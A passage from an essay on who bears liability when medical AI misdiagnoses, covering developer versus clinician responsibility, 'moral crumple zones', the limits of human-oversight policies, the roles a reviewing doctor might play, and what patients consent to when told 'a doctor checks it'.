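The law article *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people who use AI to the people who create it. It points out that contracts limiting liability distance AI companies from the harm their products cause and make injured people less likely to recover any compensation.

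Holding developers liable could also prevent more mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program misreads 1,000 of 100,000 scans and reviewers catch half of these errors. The other 500 are spread among 200 doctors, each of whom approves two or three and is unlikely to notice a pattern. The developer can find the pattern and fix the program much more easily, but it has less reason to do so if the doctors pay for the mistakes.

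*Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that Carolyn Jasik of Verily Health questioned whether a single AI service could fairly be held responsible for a whole clinical outcome when many organizations contribute to a patient's care. Responsibility is easy to assign for an eye test with two possible results because a specialist can later establish whether the result was right. It is much harder to work out who caused what when a chat program talks to a patient for months while three clinics treat her.

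The first premise includes explanation, which a company's insurance doesn't cover. A language model can answer a patient's questions at any hour, perhaps more patiently than her doctor. But the reasons it gives may have little to do with how it reached the diagnosis, and it loses nothing if they are wrong. A doctor can also rationalize when explaining her decision, but she has a reputation and a license to protect.

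### The reviewer as a crumple zone

The third premise, that a reviewing clinician can fill the role, has attracted the most criticism. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that when a complex automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. Elish's term for this person is a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the system and its builders, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

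Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The designers had not given the control room a direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored repeated earlier trouble with the plant's filters, but newspapers reported that human error was mainly to blame.

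A radiologist who sees only an AI's written report is in a similar position, because she cannot notice a tumor that the software overlooked. Her hospital decides what she sees and how many reports she gets. Johns Hopkins researchers found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Bettelheim. Writing in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, they argued that responsibility shifts "unduly" to physicians because people assume that physicians control the technology. In a European survey of radiologists cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

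*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms because people assume a human will catch the errors. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm those errors cause.

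Green's first point is only partly true of diagnosis. Clinicians in the experiments on wrong advice usually caught between a fifth and three-fifths of the AI's errors, which is poor but far from useless. His second point fits medicine better, since the federal exemption for decision support software rests on a clinician's ability to review its output. Crootof and colleagues note that Duke University worked with regulatory officials to make sure its sepsis alert qualified. (The FDA has since taken a stricter view of such alarms.)

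Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve its case. A private hospital doesn't answer to voters, but it could meet the evidence requirement. Before relying on its reviewers, for instance, it could plant errors and publish the share they catch.

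### What the human is for

Crootof and colleagues object that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what that person should do. They call one version of this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a weakness in the software, assuming that the strengths of each will add up. The combination can have weaknesses that neither had alone, such as automation bias.

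Their example of a purely automated failure comes from Michigan, where a computer system accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, and that 44% were still wrong when a human had reviewed them. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud. That was clearly better than no review, but at the audited error rate nearly half of the people accused would still have been innocent.

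"Humans in the Loop" lists nine roles that a human might play, and each requires something different. To correct errors, a clinician must be able to change the result. To justify a diagnosis to the patient, she needs to understand how the software reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. Sometimes the human is there to protect her own job, which the paper calls a "warm body" role. The paper suggests that this helps explain why the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence". If the human is there only to absorb liability, her presence may be enough, even if she can do nothing. A law that requires a human reviewer without naming the role allows a hospital to provide someone who only absorbs liability when patients expected someone who could correct errors.

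Medical bodies reply that a physician does much more than sign a form. According to the AMA, its chief executive John Whyte said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" and called for accountability and "meaningful physician oversight". A physician has options that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked. She can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and the threat of a lawsuit gives her a reason to do so. But the mock-juror experiments suggest that this threat may also give her a reason to agree with the software, so it isn't clear that liability makes her a better reviewer.

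Crootof and colleagues accept that a human can legitimately be responsible if she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. This is a sensible test for the third premise, and the doctors in the Boston clinic who read AMIE's transcript and then examined the patient passed it. A doctor who approves forty reports in ten minutes has the power but not the time, and one who never sees the images lacks the information. Both may still be liable, but a court that holds them responsible is mostly punishing them for conditions that someone else set.

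### What the patient agreed to

A patient may accept an AI diagnosis because someone told her that a doctor checks it. To decide whether she was adequately informed, *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the Michigan Law Review, applies the legal standard of what a reasonable patient would consider important. Courts already treat a change of surgeon, a trainee's involvement or the use of an outside service to read a scan as relevant to consent, and the note argues that they should treat AI the same way. Its proposed rule would require clinicians to tell patients when AI plays a meaningful part in the diagnosis, but would not give patients a veto or a right to an explanation of how the software works.

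The same reasoning arguably covers the reviewer. If the doctor signed the report without opening the scan, only the software read the scan. Telling the patient that "a doctor checks it" is then literally true but misleading about who read it.

It matters whether the doctor had time to examine the images, but the number of seconds spent is a poor guide to this by itself. Radiologists in the German screening study often read a mammogram in about 16 seconds. Doctors who work without AI don't tell patients how long they spent on a scan either.

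A clinic could fix most of this by telling patients whether a radiologist looked at their images after the software read them, or a doctor approved the software's report without looking at the images. Patients might still agree to the second kind of check, especially if the clinic also told them how accurate the software was. If they would refuse it, then by agreeing to "a doctor checks it" they consented to something the clinic didn't provide.
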